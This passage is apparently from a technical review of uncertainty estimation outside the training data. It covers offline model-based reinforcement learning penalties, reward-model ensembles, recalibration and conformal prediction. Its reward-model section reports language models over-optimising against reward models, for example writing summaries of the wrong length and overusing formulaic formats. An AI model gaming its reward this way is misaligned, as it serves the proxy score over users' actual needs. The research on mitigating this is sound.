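All four methods had close to nominal coverage on test points inside the training interval. When the test included points outside it, their coverage clearly deviated from the nominal level, and the pulls (errors divided by stated standard deviations) became more widely spread.

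The second test still pools points from inside and outside the interval, so the size of the deviation depends on the proportion of each. If 95% intervals contain 95% of outcomes inside the training range and 20% outside it, overall coverage is 87.5% when a tenth of the test points are outside and 57.5% when half are. Reporting coverage separately for the two regions would remove this dependence. Haußmann and colleagues add that a Gaussian process with a carefully chosen kernel can do better just outside the data, but that no method is reliable there without further assumptions.

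In *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026) tested five methods on a network that replaces part of a computationally intensive fluid simulation. The network was trained on data from the swirling wake behind a cylinder. They used three increasingly severe shifts: a distant region of the same wake, a steady flow between two plates (Couette flow), and random numbers. The table gives the AUROC for the part of the network that compresses and reconstructs the flow.

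| Method | Distant wake | Couette flow | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian process | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Evidential deep learning | 61.5% | 71.8% | 78.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 61.0% | 55.0% | 64.9% |
| Laplace approximation | 48.5% | 0.4% | 68.3% |

All five methods did better on random numbers than on the distant wake, which is the shift most likely to occur in use. The Laplace approximation was less uncertain on Couette flow than on familiar flow almost every time, which matches the AUROC of about 4% given in the paper's text. Yet Laplace had the best result of all five methods on Couette flow under a second metric, a Brier score computed from rescaled uncertainties and fixed thresholds, so someone who looked only at that score would have chosen the method that ranked the two flows in the wrong order.

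The comparison is less informative about the methods in general. Ebert and colleagues chose the Gaussian process's settings partly for how well they separated unfamiliar data, which favours it. They used a dropout rate of only 0.1% and limited the Laplace approximation to at most 30 parameters, which may explain why those methods did poorly. The ensemble's AUROC on the distant wake fell from 95% to 54% when they added the component that predicts the next time step. They suspect this was because they trained every copy of that component with the same compression network.

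Their main results also concern detection, not whether the uncertainty matched the error. The Gaussian process was more uncertain about Couette flow than about random numbers, although Couette flow is simple and the network might predict it well. High uncertainty on Couette flow would raise the AUROC even if the prediction was accurate.

### Testing calibration by distance

To find out whether uncertainty keeps up with error outside the support, we can group test inputs by their distance from the training data instead of by confidence:

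1. Choose a measure of distance before looking at the results.
2. Collect labelled test inputs at many distances, including some well beyond the training data.
3. Sort the inputs by distance and divide them into groups.
4. For each group, compute the error, the stated uncertainty and the gap between them. For a classifier this means accuracy and mean confidence, and for numerical predictions the root mean squared error and the root mean stated variance. Also record what share of the group the alarm threshold flags.
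5. Repeat the analysis with a different measure of distance.

If uncertainty levels off, the error will rise from group to group while the stated uncertainty and the share of flagged inputs stay roughly constant. Kurniawan and colleagues ran a similar test on carbon, using the compression or stretching of the crystal as the measure of distance.

In the opening example, a perfect distance measure would rank the 200 out-of-support images as farthest from the training data. Mean confidence and accuracy would both be 0.88 on the other 9,800 images, but on these 200, mean confidence would be 0.70 and accuracy 0.20. To show this gap, the farthest group must be small enough to exclude most familiar images. With ten equal groups, it would contain the 200 out-of-support images and 800 familiar ones, and the gap between its confidence and accuracy would probably be only about 10 points. Detecting the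 full 50-point gap would take few labels, because even with just ten out-of-support images, the standard error of the accuracy would be about 13 points.

In the appendix to *GEM-FI*, Mohammed and colleagues measured how far images from the CIFAR-10 test set, CIFAR-100 and a house-number dataset were from their ten nearest neighbours among the CIFAR-10 training images. They measured distance using the network's internal features instead of the pixels. Uncertainty rose with distance on all three datasets, more steeply for their own methods than for the baseline. Log loss and Brier score worsened with distance, as did accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images. At the same distance, their methods generally did better than the baseline on at least one of log loss and Brier score.

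These plots don't quite show whether uncertainty rose enough. Mohammed and colleagues present the log loss and Brier score as measures of calibration, but both also depend on accuracy. The gap between confidence and accuracy in each group would be a more direct check. For house numbers and CIFAR-100, that gap would show little more than the confidence itself, because the network has no correct class to choose. Corrupted CIFAR-10 images would be more useful, since they keep their original labels.

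The distance measure can also be wrong. If an unfamiliar image has features that overlap with those of familiar images, neither the network nor a distance computed from those features will identify it as unfamiliar. This error is more likely to go unnoticed with GEM-FI, which also uses the density of training features to adjust its uncertainty. A second measure should therefore use a different source, such as another network's features or a physical property of the input, like rainfall.

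Two reasonable measures of support may disagree about individual inputs. GEM-FI learns a quantity called energy, which is meant to be higher where the training data offer less support. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between energy and nearest-neighbour distance was 0.74, where 1 would mean the two order the images identically. Energy did not always rise steadily with distance, especially near class boundaries. Mohammed and colleagues describe the distance measure as crude and do not claim that energy measures support directly. If uncertainty levels off as one measure rises but not as another does, the levelling off may be due more to the measure than to the network.

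The hardest part is often finding labelled inputs far from the training data. Nobody can test the river network on a storm larger than any on record. A developer could remove the largest recorded storms, retrain the network on the rest, and use the removed storms as the distant group. This would test extrapolation from moderate storms to large ones, but the network's uncertainty could still level off beyond the largest recorded storm.

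## What goes wrong when decisions rely on moderate uncertainty scores

An uncertainty score affects outcomes only through the decisions that people or algorithms base on it. Suppose a developer has 10,000 river forecasts from a neural network, 9,800 for days within the range of the training data and 200 for days outside it. The network gives all 200 a standard deviation between the 50th and 70th percentiles of those it gives the other 9,800, although its errors on the 200 are far larger.

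The simplest rule is a cut-off, which discards the forecasts with the highest uncertainty. A cut-off at the 95th percentile of uncertainty on familiar days keeps 9,310 familiar forecasts and all 200 out-of-support ones, so the out-of-support share rises only from 2.0% to 2.1%.

A developer choosing examples for further training might prefer those with moderate uncertainty, reasoning that the most uncertain examples are mostly noise and the least uncertain ones are redundant. Keeping only the days between the 50th and 70th percentiles of uncertainty gives 1,960 familiar days and all 200 out-of-support days, so the out-of-support share rises to 9.3%. This helps if someone then measures the true river levels, because the network most needs to learn from the out-of-support days. But if the network's own forecasts serve as the labels, the training data will include its largest errors.

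A system that has to choose between options can instead subtract a penalty from each option's estimated value:

score = estimated value − λ × uncertainty.

The weight λ sets how much the rule subtracts from the estimate for each unit of uncertainty. A high enough estimate can therefore offset any amount of uncertainty.

### How large the penalty has to be

The table compares three options under two weights.

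| Option | Estimated value | Uncertainty | True value | Score, λ = 2 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Out-of-support | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Difficult but valid | 4.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

With a weight of 2, the worthless out-of-support option ranks first. The familiar option beats it only if 5 − λ is less than 2.5 − 0.1λ, so the weight λ must exceed 2.5/0.9, or about 2.8. With a weight of 3, the familiar option ranks first, but the difficult option, which is the best of the three, ranks last. No weight ranks the difficult option above the out-of-support one, because they have the same uncertainty and the out-of-support one has the higher estimate.

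A weight of 1 would have been enough to reject the out-of-support option if its uncertainty had matched its error of 5. When uncertainty levels off and the error keeps growing, the weight needed to reject the option grows too. With an estimate of 10 and an uncertainty still at 1, the weight needed would be 8.3.

### Why optimisation finds overestimated options

Suppose one option in 1,000 is like the out-of-support option in the table, with a higher penalised score than every valid option. A random choice would pick such an option 0.1% of the time. An optimiser that scores 1,000 random options and takes the best would pick one 63% of the time, or 99% of the time with 5,000 options. A test on randomly chosen inputs could therefore miss an error that affects most of the optimiser's choices.

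An uncertainty penalty changes the ranking of options only where their uncertainty differs. If uncertainty is 1 everywhere outside the training data, every option there loses the same amount, and their order depends only on their estimated values. A search for the best option then tends to select the most overestimated of these. If uncertainty varies, the search also favours options whose uncertainty is too low.

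### Penalties in learned simulators

Much of the evidence on uncertainty penalties comes from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) on a fixed set of recorded experience. One approach trains a simulator on the records, then trains the policy on simulated sequences of steps, called rollouts. The policy may learn to reach states where the simulator wrongly predicts high rewards, and no new data from the real environment will correct the mistake.

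*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) subtracts a penalty, λu(s, a), from the simulated reward for taking action a in state s, where u is the simulator's uncertainty. Many earlier methods kept the policy close to the recorded actions, but MOPO is designed to let it go outside the region covered by the data when the expected gain outweighs the penalty.

Its guarantee starts from an exact formula for the simulator's error. Let G(s, a) be the amount by which the simulator overstates the expected value of the next state, and let γ be the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. Then

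simulated return − true return = γ × the expected discounted sum of G along the simulated rollout.

If λu is at least γ|G| for every state and action, the penalised return cannot exceed the true return, so a policy that does well under the penalty will do at least as well in reality. The out-of-support option in the table violates this condition because its penalty is 2 and its overestimate is 5.

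Yu and colleagues proved the result for an ideal u that bounds the simulator's error everywhere, but their implementation estimates u with a heuristic. MOPO uses the largest noise level that any ensemble member predicts, as Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022) explain in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, so members could disagree strongly about the next state without raising the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents reward minus weighted uncertainty as the generic form, but it describes the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods as disagreement within an ensemble.

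Lu and colleagues compared six uncertainty measures with the simulator's error on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. They tested the measures on recordings of other policies. They then trained policies in the simulator without a penalty, picked the five whose returns the simulator overestimated most, and replayed their actions in the true environment. The table gives the rank correlation between uncertainty and error for three of the measures.

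| Measure | HalfCheetah, other recordings | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between two members | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

On HalfCheetah, uncertainty predicted error clearly less well on the rollouts where the policy exploited the simulator. On Hopper, it predicted error about as well as before, so the decline is not inevitable. The test may be too lenient, because these policies were trained without an uncertainty penalty and so were not rewarded for finding states where uncertainty is understated.

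The uncertainty measures detected large errors better than they detected distance from the data. For the ensemble standard deviation, the AUROC was 0.90 for the largest 10% of errors and 0.79 for the most distant 10% of steps. Some distant steps had low uncertainty, and this was sometimes justified. In the rollouts, error rose in spikes rather than steadily with distance, and the simulator often recovered afterwards. Lu and colleagues suggest that these methods may succeed partly because they train on steps that are outside the data but accurate. A penalty on distance alone would discourage such steps.

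They also tuned the penalty separately for each of 12 datasets. Where the tuning selected the ensemble standard deviation as the penalty, the best weight ranged from 0.99 to 37, whereas the original MOPO experiments had tried only 1 and 5. Tuning the weight along with the rollout length, the number of models and the type of penalty raised the average score from 34 to 65, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. A weight that works on one dataset can therefore be far too small or too large on another. Finding the right one usually takes trials in the real environment, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

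### Replacing or supplementing ensemble uncertainty

Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *SUMO*, argue that ensembles can be unreliable because their uncertainty depends on how well the models have learned. They measure uncertainty as log(1 + d), where d is the distance from a simulated step (the state, the action and the predicted next state) to its nearest neighbour in the recorded data.

On 15 datasets, this measure's rank correlation with the simulator's error ranged from 0.73 to 0.88, compared with 0.62 to 0.79 for MOPO's measure. Using this measure in MOPO raised the average score from 59.7 to 69.3, although the score fell on four datasets. The predicted next state seems to matter, since leaving it out lowered the average correlation from 0.83 to 0.63 in tests on six datasets. These robots have fairly compact numerical states, so the results don't show that the same distance would work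 for images.

Some methods end a rollout when it becomes too uncertain. In *Uncertainty-driven Trajectory Truncation for Data Augmentation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023) add up the uncertainty along the rollout and end it when the total passes a limit. The limit is the highest uncertainty of any recorded step, divided by an adjustable constant. If the highest value is 1.0 and the constant is 2, the limit is 0.5. Ignoring discounting, a rollout with an uncertainty of 0.2 per step would stop at the third step.

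Stopping a rollout when its summed uncertainty scores get too high limits long runs of moderate uncertainty, but a single bad step with a score of 0.2 still gets through. The rule also stops accurate rollouts with the same scores. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report significant improvements from adding it to MOPO and other methods.

Agand and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Static Datasets*, combined several checks in a method called MoReBRAC. One check uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct the recorded data, to test whether a simulated step resembles that data. Two others measure how much the prediction varies under small changes to the input and under Monte Carlo dropout. The table shows the average score after removing one component at a time.

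| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 76.9 |
| Without the input-change check | 75.3 |
| Without Monte Carlo dropout | 72.6 |
| Without the reward penalty | 66.7 |
| Without the autoencoder | 29.6 |

Resemblance to the data thus mattered far more than dropout uncertainty. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the autoencoder also determines the reward penalty and when to end a rollout, while the dropout check used only three passes. The complete method scored only slightly higher than ReBRAC, the simulator-free method it builds on (76.9 versus 76.3). It did better on recordings of random behaviour and worse on recordings of experts.

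Researchers still penalize ensemble uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a version of MOPO to real robots, penalizing epistemic uncertainty.

### The edge-of-reach explanation

Many of these papers attribute the failures of offline learning to errors in the simulator. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) challenged this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned simulator with the true environment, which has no prediction errors and so reduces the uncertainty penalty to zero. If simulator errors were the problem, performance should have improved, but it did not.

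| Dataset | Learned simulator with penalty | True environment |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |

Sims and colleagues trace the collapse to short rollouts. The algorithm estimates the value of an action from its reward plus the estimated value of the next state:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, a′).

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy would take there. Each rollout starts from a recorded state and lasts only a few steps, to stop simulator errors from accumulating. Some states are reachable only on the last step. They appear as s′ but never as s, so the algorithm uses their values without ever correcting them. Training then pushes the policy toward the states whose values are too high, and the overestimates spread to other states.

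Simulated rewards stayed below 10, but they would have had to reach about 10⁸ for simulator errors to cause the enormous value estimates. In a simple test environment, correcting the values of 0.4% of the states solved the problem. Sims and colleagues also trained an ensemble of value estimators and used the lowest estimate for each next state. This method scored 90.6 on the Hopper dataset with the learned simulator and 101.6 with the true environment.

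They conclude that uncertainty penalties have worked on these benchmarks largely by accident, because simulator uncertainty tends to be higher where uncorrected values occur. Benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence about simulator uncertainty. For example, part of the improvement from SUMO could come from avoiding uncorrected values. This objection does not apply to the correlations that Lu and colleagues and Qiao and colleagues measured, because they compare uncertainty directly with simulator error.

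In the edge-of-reach mechanism, optimisation still exploits estimates that no data constrain, but the estimates come from the value function instead of the simulator. The remedy also relies on an ensemble disagreeing about edge-of-reach states, which it did in the simple test environment. Sims and colleagues note that simulators for the main benchmarks are highly accurate. Where simulators are less accurate, both problems may occur together.

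### Ensembles of reward models

In language-model training, the reward model takes the place of the simulator. It usually learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. As optimisation continues, the predicted reward often keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls, which is called over-optimisation.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles of five reward models and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus the variance multiplied by a weight. The example below uses a weight of 0.5.

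| Response | True value | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One model wrong | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 11 | 3 | 1 | −5 |
| All models wrong | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Using the lowest score or a variance penalty protects against a single faulty model, but using the mean does not. None of the three protects against an error that all five models share.

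Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model, with seven billion parameters, as a stand-in for human judgement, both to label the training data for the smaller models and to measure the final quality. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then optimised in two ways.

Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. With up to 12,500 responses, Coste and colleagues saw no over-optimisation when they used the lowest score in an ensemble of reward models or penalised variance between the scores. Using the mean score still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved final quality over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

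With reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the variance penalty both reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to do the same, which noticeably reduced quality.

With noisy labels, the variance between the reward models grew about 2.5-fold during training on their mean score, but only about 20% when training included the variance penalty. Without the penalty, training moved towards responses on which the models disagreed. However, the experiment could not detect errors that the small models shared with the large one.

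Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for shared errors using real preference data. For each task and model size, they pretrained five models from different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, for a total of 25 reward models. These models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But on two of the tasks, models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

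When one reward model overestimated its preferred responses, others from the same pretraining run tended to overestimate them too, while models from different runs gave those responses significantly lower scores. This gap persisted in larger models. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs therefore worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than single models. Coste and colleagues used ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

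Combining reward models also takes some care, because training on pairs of responses determines only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. If one model adds 5 to both rewards, it still ranks the responses the same way, but the gap between its rewards and the other models' looks like disagreement. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training loss that keeps the sum of each pair's rewards close to zero.

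Even the more diverse ensembles did not eliminate over-optimisation. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. All the reward models in an ensemble gave higher scores to outputs with these flaws, so their disagreement did not reveal the problem. Shared training data limit any ensemble in the same way.

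Much later work has reduced the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) got about the same quality from one network with three output layers as from three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other variants, including ensembles that train only small added sets of weights and methods that average the weights of several models. Sharing more of the network saves computation, but it probably also makes the ensemble members more likely to make the same errors.

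## What recalibration and conformal prediction can and cannot correct

Recalibration can correct a trained network's uncertainty without retraining the network. Developers compare the predicted uncertainty with the network's errors on held-out labelled examples, called the calibration set, and adjust the uncertainty to fit. Conformal prediction uses the same kind of data to build intervals with guaranteed coverage. Both methods work well on inputs like those in the calibration set, but that set contains no information about the network's errors on very different inputs.

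### Methods that adjust the score

Temperature scaling divides all of a classifier's logits by one constant, the temperature. Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on the calibration set. The overconfident two-class network has margins of 4, a confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 90%. Its best temperature is 1.82, which reduces the margins to 2.2 and the confidence to 0.90. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class doesn't change.

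Platt scaling, an older method for two classes, turns the logit z into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−(az + b))), where a and b are again the values that minimize log loss. Temperature scaling is the special case a = 1/T and b = 0.

Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function to the calibration set by minimizing squared error, then replaces each confidence with the function's value. Suppose equal numbers of predictions have confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, with accuracies of 0.55, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.80. The new confidences are 0.55, 0.625, 0.625 and 0.80. The middle two groups merge because accuracy falls between them as confidence rises.

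For numerical predictions, Levi and colleagues multiply every stated standard deviation by one factor s, by analogy with temperature scaling. *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (2021) gives the best factor for normal errors as

s = √( (1/m) Σ (y_i − μ_i)² / σ_i² ),

where m is the number of calibration examples. This is the root mean square of the pulls, so if errors are typically 1.5 times the stated deviation, s is 1.5. A more flexible version, which *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) describes, replaces the variance σ² with aσ² + b.

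Guo and colleagues compared several methods for classifiers. The table gives the ECE on familiar test data for some of their networks.

| Data | Before | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (110-layer ResNet) | 16.5% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (110-layer ResNet) | 4.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet (152-layer ResNet) | 5.5% | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| 20 News (articles) | 8.0% | 4.1% | 5.5% |
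| Reuters (articles) | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.2% |

A single constant, which takes a fraction of a second to fit, removed most of the calibration error on the image datasets. More flexible methods were often worse. Matrix scaling, which extends Platt scaling to many classes with a full matrix of weights, raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.5% because it overfitted the calibration set. Guo and colleagues state that all of these methods require the training, calibration and test data to come from the same distribution.

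### Why the error outside the support remains

Suppose the river network's errors are typically 1.5 times its stated standard deviation inside the support and 9 times outside it. Variance scaling fitted on familiar days multiplies every standard deviation by 1.5. This corrects the standard deviations for familiar days, but errors outside the support are still typically 6 times the new standard deviation. For a storm with an error of 216 cm, the standard deviation rises from 24 to 36 cm. The alarm threshold at the 95th percentile rises by the same factor, from 60 to 90 cm, so the storm is no closer to triggering the alarm.

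Adding some labelled storms to the calibration set would not solve this, because the same factor multiplies the standard deviation on every day. If 2% of the calibration days were outside the support, the best factor would be √(0.98 × 1.5² + 0.02 × 9²), or about 1.96. The standard deviations would then be 30% too large on familiar days and still 4.6 times too small on days outside the support.

The underlying limitation is that these methods adjust the score without using the input's distance from the data. Variance scaling with one factor keeps all inputs in the same order of uncertainty, as does temperature scaling with two classes. Isotonic regression can create ties but can't reverse two scores. With many classes, temperature scaling can change the order of inputs, as in this example with ten classes:

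| Input | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One close rival, 2 below the top logit | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Nine equal rivals, each 4.5 below | 0.91 | 0.51 |

The order changes because the two inputs divide the remaining probability differently among the other classes. An unfamiliar input could be in either row.

Experiments under shift support this. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested recalibration on networks for satellite images. Fitting a temperature to clear images barely changed one network's ECE on cloudy images, from 0.400 to 0.403. Hekler and colleagues found that recalibration helped newer image classifiers on familiar images and under mild corruption, but could worsen calibration under severe corruption. This is probably because the classifiers were underconfident on familiar images, so recalibration raises their confidence, which worsens calibration once corruption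 has lowered their accuracy.

A correction can also depend on the input. Some methods for graph networks learn a separate temperature for each node, but *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) argues that they fail in the same way because their training and test data come from one distribution. For numerical predictions, *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty* (Pernot, 2023) tests dividing the data into bins by an input feature and fitting a separate variance factor in each. If the feature were rainfall, this could correct a network that is overconfident on wet days, but not its uncertainty for a storm with twice the record rainfall, because that bin would have no data from which to fit a factor.

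### Recalibration in a search for new materials

Dale, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Active Learning Fails*, tested whether recalibration on familiar materials carries over to unfamiliar ones, with a focus on active learning, where a model's uncertainty determines which examples researchers label next. They removed every compound containing fluorine, or every compound containing iron, from a database of calculated material properties, and trained models on the rest. In another test, on how well molecules dissolve in water, they used clustering to separate out unfamiliar molecules.

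The main models were ALIGNN networks, which represent a material as a graph of atoms and bonds. The table shows how much a single network's mean absolute error grew on the omitted compounds.

| Property and omitted element | Familiar compounds | Omitted compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Formation energy (eV per atom), fluorine | 0.036 | 1.091 |
| Formation energy (eV per atom), iron | 0.037 | 0.064 |
| Band gap (eV), fluorine | 0.137 | 1.244 |
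| Band gap (eV), iron | 0.155 | 0.171 |

Fluorine compounds were clearly beyond what the networks had learned, while iron compounds were much closer to familiar data. Dale and colleagues measured uncertainty as the spread of predictions from either five separately trained networks or many slightly altered copies of one network. They recalibrated these uncertainties on familiar test compounds, using either a linear formula (aσ + b) or a small neural network that took the prediction and its uncertainty as inputs.

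Better calibration on familiar compounds did not reliably indicate whether calibration on unfamiliar ones would improve or worsen. For formation energy, the small network removed almost all the miscalibration on familiar compounds, but the linear formula carried over slightly better to the unfamiliar fluorine compounds. For band gaps, the linear formula failed on familiar compounds because the errors were not normally distributed, yet it improved calibration on unfamiliar ones. Dale and colleagues correctly conclude that recalibration on familiar data can degrade uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data, but it does not always do so.

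They then repeatedly added the most uncertain of the omitted compounds to the training data and retrained the models. For the formation energy of fluorine compounds, choosing at random worked about as well or better until the models had received 20% of the available compounds. For their band gaps, no measure of uncertainty beat random choice. The linear formula made little difference, as expected, because it keeps the scores in the same order. Results varied too much between repeats for any method to be clearly best. But if the most uncertain compounds are no more useful than random ones, the problem is their ranking, which rescaling can't change.

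### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage without assuming that the errors are normal or that the network is any good. The split version has four steps:

1. Train the network on one part of the data and set aside m examples for calibration.
2. Compute a score for each calibration example that measures how badly the prediction missed, such as the absolute error.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (m + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the acceptable share of misses. Call this value q.
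4. For a new input, state the interval from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q.

With 99 calibration days and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest error. If the new day comes from the same source as the calibration days, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90, in which case the interval contains the true river level.

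This argument requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration and test examples would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition, but an out-of-support test input violates it. If 10% of test points lie outside the support, and the intervals cover 20% of those and 90% of the rest, overall coverage falls from 90% to 83%.

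Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is only marginal, meaning it applies to average coverage over all inputs. If the calibration set also contained 10% out-of-support points, the method would widen the intervals until overall coverage reached 90%. Coverage could still be 97.8% inside the support and 20% outside it.

The interval's width can vary between inputs. If the score is the error divided by the predicted standard deviation, the interval becomes the prediction plus or minus q times that standard deviation. This is variance scaling with a better choice of factor, so the interval stops widening wherever the standard deviation stops growing.

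### Weighting the calibration examples

Weighted conformal prediction, from *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), relaxes exchangeability. It applies when the frequencies of inputs change but the relation between inputs and outcomes does not. Each calibration example receives a weight equal to the density ratio

w(x) = density of x in the new data / density of x in the training data.

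Suppose 80 of 100 calibration days are dry, with errors below 20 cm, and the other 20 are wet, with errors of 21, 22 and so on up to 40 cm. For 90% coverage, ordinary split conformal prediction sets q at 31 cm. In a wetter decade when 60% of days are wet, those intervals would cover only about 73% of days. Weighted conformal prediction weights each day by the density ratio, which is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for dry days and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for wet ones. The calibration weights add up to 100. A new wet day adds a weight of 3, which the method assigns to an infinite error, so the total is 103. Adding the weights in order of increasing error, the sum reaches 90% of that total at 38 cm, which becomes q. Coverage rises to about 94%.

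The correction makes the result depend on a few heavily weighted examples. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes this as a smaller effective sample, which makes coverage more variable. The usual estimate of its size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example this is 100²/200 = 50, so the 100 days count as about 50 equally weighted days.

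Outside the support of the training data, the training density is zero and the ratio is infinite. No calibration example can represent an input there, however heavily we weight the example. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) lists two conditions for this kind of weighting: the outcomes for a given input must still follow the same distribution, and the support of the original data must cover the new data.

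With the true ratio, the method would at least fail visibly. In the river example, once the new day's own weight exceeds about 11, more than 10% of the total weight lies at infinity and the 90% interval becomes infinitely wide. But *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) calls a known ratio the key assumption, and in practice developers usually have to estimate it. One way is to train a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones. If its training data contains equal numbers of each and it gives the record storm a 75% chance of being new, the estimated ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The storm then gets the same interval as an ordinary wet day, 38 cm on either side of the prediction.

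*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies how far coverage can fall for one calibration set. For 90% intervals, its bound depends partly on the average ratio among the 10% of new inputs with the highest ratios. If any new inputs lie outside the support, that average is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

### An extra class for unfamiliar inputs

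A common rule is to reject an input if its epistemic uncertainty is above the 95th percentile for familiar inputs, and otherwise to classify it. In *Unified uncertainty calibration*, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023) replace this threshold with an additional class. They relabel the 5% most uncertain familiar validation images as "unfamiliar". They then fit a function that converts the uncertainty score into a logit for the new class, and apply softmax to all the logits.

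Suppose an image has logits of 2 and 1 for the two known classes and its uncertainty converts to a logit of 2.5. The probability that it is unfamiliar is 0.55, so the system rejects it. If the top class had a logit of 8 and the uncertainty were the same, that probability would be 0.004. The method can reject an input with moderate epistemic uncertainty when neither known class has a high logit, which a threshold on epistemic uncertainty alone can't do. It will also reject familiar images with the same combination of scores.

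Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz fitted the function on ImageNet, without using any unfamiliar images. The table compares their method with the threshold rule, using the distance to the nearest neighbours in the network's features as the uncertainty score. On the last two datasets, the correct answer is always "unfamiliar".

| Test images | Error, threshold | Error, extra class | ECE, threshold | ECE, extra class |
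|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet | 27.4% | 27.1% | 7.3% | 6.5% |
| Artistic renditions of known classes | 81.4% | 82.1% | 54.5% | 57.4% |
| Other classes, easy to distinguish (iNaturalist) | 58.5% | 51.1% | 19.6% | 14.6% |
| Other classes, similar in appearance (SSB-Hard) | 87.1% | 85.1% | 49.9% | 48.2% |

The extra class helped most with images that were easy to distinguish. The method still accepted 85% of the unfamiliar images that resembled known classes, and it did slightly worse on artistic renditions. It assumes that unfamiliar images have scores similar to those of the most uncertain familiar images. It also doesn't change the uncertainty score, so if that score levels off within the range of ordinary images, the fitted function can only use the class logits to distinguish unfamiliar images from ordinary ones.

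### Extrapolating with physics or distance

In materials science, an accurate physical model can keep predictions reasonable outside the data, but it doesn't automatically improve conformal intervals. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (Bahmani, 2026) predicts the stress in soft tissue as it stretches, using networks that predict a lower and an upper quantile and whose structure enforces physical rules such as stability. The conformal step measures how far each calibration outcome lies outside the predicted range, then widens the range at both ends by the appropriate quantile of those distances.

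Measurements from one stretching test are strongly correlated, so they are not exchangeable with measurements from another. Bahmani therefore scored each test by its largest prediction error and assumed only that whole tests are exchangeable. This gave wider intervals than treating every measurement separately.

On simulated artery walls, the predictions followed the true response well beyond the largest strain in the training data, but at very large strains the intervals became narrower than the spread of the data. The conformal step widens the interval by the same amount of stress at every strain, while the spread between simulated arteries grew with strain. Bahmani notes that the intervals mainly reflect aleatoric uncertainty and recommends collecting data at the larger strains and retraining.

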